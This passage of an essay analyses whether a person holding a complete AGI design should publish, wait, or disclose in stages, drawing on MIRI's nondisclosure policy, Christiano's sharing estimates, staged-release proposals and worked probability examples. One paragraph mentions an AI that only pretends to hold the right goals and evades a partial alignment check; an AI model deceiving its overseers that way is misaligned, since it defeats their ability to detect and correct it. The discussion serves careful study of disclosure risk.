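The main risk of waiting is that somebody else may disclose the design or build from it first. The harm this might do is already part of *B* and *H*, which compare publishing with secrecy and all its dangers, so it shouldn't be counted again. But the finder would also lose the option to publish usefully later. A 25 percent chance of that happening during the wait lowers the value of waiting from 0.40 to 0.30. Publishing at once would be better only if the chance were above 62.5 percent.

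The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, made waiting to publish its normal policy. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI could then decide later which findings to develop and whether to share them with everyone or only with groups it trusted. Its researchers had also noticed that they held back from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they could tell a colleague about an idea first and consider publication later.

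Another reason MIRI gave was that outsiders had little use for half-confused early ideas, which clearly doesn't apply to a workable AGI design. MIRI also expected its policy to make it harder to hire researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It acknowledged that the longer it waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on its work and the more likely they were to duplicate it.

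By 2024 MIRI had moved its main effort from research to policy and communications. We can't conclude that secrecy held the research back, because an open group might have failed at the same problems. But outsiders can't easily judge the secrecy policy when they can't see most of the work.

Scott Alexander also recommends waiting, but he would wait before restricting openness. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that campaigning to ban open weights now would use up goodwill toward people worried about AI and would fail anyway, because the companies that favour open weights are powerful and sure they are right. He expects small disasters to prompt a government to act, so he thinks people should save their influence for dangers where reacting after the first disaster would be too late. He also thinks open weights could bring a large benefit, because people could own their AI instead of depending on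 a few companies.

His reasoning and MIRI's both favour keeping a choice open, but they lead to different policies. A government that allows open weights can later ban new releases, although it can't recall models people have already downloaded. A finder who publishes a complete AGI design has no similar way to limit the damage.

### Using a best guess, a range or the worst case

Paul Christiano thinks people should decide what to share by comparing their best estimates of the harms and benefits, even if those estimates are little better than guesses. In 2023 he applied this to ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and was deciding how much of its work to publish. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. Developers who underestimate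 their systems take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to the abilities they know about. He thought better understanding could realistically cut the risk by tens of percent.

The main drawback was that the information might speed up AI. Christiano thought this effect was smaller than people feared, because early progress uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that each day lost by speeding up language-model agents now would be offset by half a day regained later. A later day would be worth about twice as much, because people could study more dangerous systems and governments would be paying attention. The loss and gain would then cancel out. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the regained time from zero to 0.9 days, which would put the result anywhere from a loss of one present day to a gain of 0.8.

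He was defending the release of test results and the small design improvements that are hard to separate from them, so his 5-to-10 ratio doesn't apply to a complete AGI design. His method still applies, as does his warning that there is "no default 'safe' option", because keeping people ignorant can also lead to catastrophe.

A best guess is easy to use but may be very fragile. If the person in the waiting example had to decide immediately, their best guess for *c* would be 0.915, just above the break-even value of 0.90. Lowering the probability of the favourable case from 50 to 38 percent would reverse the decision, and there are no past cases to show which probability is right. The unilateralist's curse also gives finders reason to distrust a guess that favours publishing. Christiano himself opposes small groups acting alone against the consensus about a risk. He believed that most AI safety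 researchers supported sharing the kind of information he had in mind, but someone with a secret design can't survey them about that design.

The person should also work out the result in each possible case before averaging. Suppose safety is equally likely to turn out cheap or expensive, and each of twenty builders is certain to be careful if it is cheap but only 80 percent likely, independently of the others, if it is expensive. The chance that all twenty are careful is 100 percent in the first case and about 1 percent in the second, which averages to about 51 percent. Averaging each builder's chances first gives 90 percent, which would wrongly put the chance that all twenty are careful at about 12 percent.

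The finder could use a range instead of a single number. If *c* might be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.97, publishing is worth between −1 and 0.70. A cautious rule is to act only if acting is the better choice at every value in the range, which here means staying silent. But this treats silence as the default. If the finder had to justify silence in the same way, the rule would forbid that too, because publishing is better at some values in the range.

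The choice of range can also decide the answer. Commey compared four policies: keeping a model under the developer's control, giving it to chosen defenders before releasing it, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with hardly any. Commey ran the comparison three times, each with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs but with wider or narrower limits on those inputs. Each policy was best for some combinations, but how often depended strongly on the limits, so someone who prefers one policy can easily choose limits that support it.

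A third approach is to guard against the worst case. Navaie argues that safety research should do this because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. If a system passes 99.9 percent of its tests, the 0.1 percent it fails matter most. Navaie cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable accident record. The principle is that people should demand stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

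This is a good standard for claiming that a system is safe, but it is harder to apply to the choice between publishing and secrecy. Passengers stay on the ground if a regulator refuses to approve an aircraft, but a careless company may still discover an AGI design that a researcher withholds. The worst result of publishing is that an AGI kills everyone, and the same could happen under secrecy, so comparing worst cases can't show which choice is better.

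A milder version minimises the largest regret. Someone who publishes by mistake regrets losing *H*, and someone who stays silent by mistake regrets missing *B*. With *H* at nine times *B*, following this rule always means staying silent. Because the rule ignores how likely each result is, this would be true even if *c* were 99.9 percent, when publishing has an expected value of almost *B*.

Averaging over the possible cases seems the most defensible of the three, with the range used to check whether small changes in the guesses reverse the answer. If they do, the finder has a good reason to stay silent for now, because they can still publish later if they learn more, though silence isn't necessarily safer.

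### Between silence and publication

There are many possible steps between silence and full publication. *Real Option AI* (2025) describes AI companies as tending to release products through long quiet periods, bursts of small reversible changes, and occasional larger changes that are harder to reverse. Someone with a design has fewer reversible steps, because people can't unlearn what they have read, so it makes sense to start with the steps that reveal least.

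**Publishing only the safety techniques** makes it easier to be careful, so it could raise the careful share among groups that later find the design themselves. Suppose 5 of 20 such groups would be careful anyway, and 6 of the other 15 become careful once they have the techniques, because they had been careless out of ignorance. The careful share rises from 25 to 55 percent. The other nine might ignore even techniques that are easy to use. The finder would learn which developers adopted the techniques, which is some evidence of how they would treat a full design.

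A safety technique can also help people build more capable systems, and MIRI thought it would be very difficult to tell in advance whether a new idea about alignment would do so. It compared the possibilities to two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which limits errors but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

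Some alignment researchers also worry that a partial solution would give developers false confidence. It might train an AI to have the right goals but fail to detect an AI that only pretends to have them. Suppose each system built without the technique has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the technique halves this. Two developers will go ahead regardless, while three are waiting for a full solution. Without the technique, the overall chance of disaster is 19 percent. Publishing it lowers this to 10 percent if the three keep waiting, but raises it to 23 percent if they decide the problem is solved and go ahead too.

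A researcher who finds a partial solution could publish it with a clear account of its flaws, but developers who don't believe in the remaining danger may ignore the warning. Others argue that most developers will build AGI whether or not anyone has a solution, so a partial one does more good than harm. They add that a researcher who hides partial results has to finish the solution without help or criticism. The need for help and criticism is a strong reason to show the work to a few people, perhaps five or twenty at first, but a weaker reason to publish it.

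**Briefing chosen developers** about the design itself raises the careful share only if the finder chooses well. If each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful, three have only a 51 percent chance of all being careful. Briefing several might also start a race between them. But a single developer might gain enormous power, and nobody outside it could check its work. The finder would learn whether other experts think the design works and how hard it would be to control, but a leak could make the design public.

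Letting one person choose also raises a political objection. Bostrom describes a similar dispute over who should hear about AI capabilities. Technocrats may fear that a wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding, as they think it did over genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy reply that the matter is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

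A briefing could give careful groups time to prepare defences before anyone else has the design. Commey works out the chance of this for a finished model. If defenders complete their preparations at a rate μ (mu), attackers get a substitute at a rate λ, and public release comes after τ (tau) years, the chance that the defenders are ready before either event is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If λ is 0.95 and defenders need a year on average, a one-year head start succeeds 44 percent of the time. A two-year head start raises this only to 50 percent, and never releasing publicly would raise it only to 51 percent. If defenders needed six months on average, the two-year head start would succeed 68 percent of the time. Choosing recipients who can act quickly therefore matters more than giving slow ones a longer head start. Real results would probably be worse, because the formula leaves out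 leaks from the chosen recipients.

**Staged release** usually means letting more people use a system over time. Özcan and colleagues suggest that researchers with verified credentials could download the more dangerous models, just as medical databases such as UK Biobank give approved scientists access to patient data. Others could experiment with a model in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that doesn't give them the weights. The developer can see how people use the system and stop if something goes wrong.

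To do this with an AGI design, the finder would have to build the AGI first, which may be the most dangerous step of all. The finder could instead release the design in stages, perhaps an outline first and the details a year later. This wouldn't require building an AGI, but the finder couldn't take back any stage. Early stages would probably reach the strongest groups first, since they could fill in the gaps, so the careful share would rise only if those groups were also more careful. The finder might learn something about *c* from how they react to an outline, but they could hide their reaction by working in secret.

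Another developer can also make the stages pointless by releasing a similar system. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general tests of ability. Özcan and colleagues warn that those tests don't measure the same dangers as Anthropic's tests, but the example still shows that one company's caution may achieve little.

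**Withholding key details** lets the finder prove that a design works without explaining how to build it. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to reconcile openness in safety research with protecting dangerous or commercially confidential information. The finder could similarly let a few vetted researchers repeat the result while the public saw only the evidence. This would properly check the finder's claims, but it wouldn't reliably raise the careful share, because the missing details would stop the groups with the least skill or money, whether or not they were careful. Convincing evidence might also spur rich companies to find the missing parts themselves, as news of GPT-3 spurred its imitators.

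Before publishing anything, the finder could test how hard the omitted details are to reconstruct. They might give the edited version to a trusted team, with the AI agents and computers that a real builder would have, and time how long the team takes to fill in the rest. If the team needed only two weeks, leaving out the details would protect very little. If the team failed, the result would be less informative, since thousands of readers might succeed even if one team could not.

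Bostrom suggests **being open early and closed later** for a project that is still far from AGI. The project gets outside criticism and help while its results are fairly harmless, and it can see how others use what it shares. Early openness may also build goodwill among rivals, which might raise the careful share. But most of this goodwill comes from promises that are hard to break, which could prevent the project from closing when the danger grows.

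The project also has to recognise when to stop publishing, because results that seem harmless one at a time may add up to most of a design, leaving somebody else to find the last piece. A person who already holds a complete design is past the point where publishing should have stopped.
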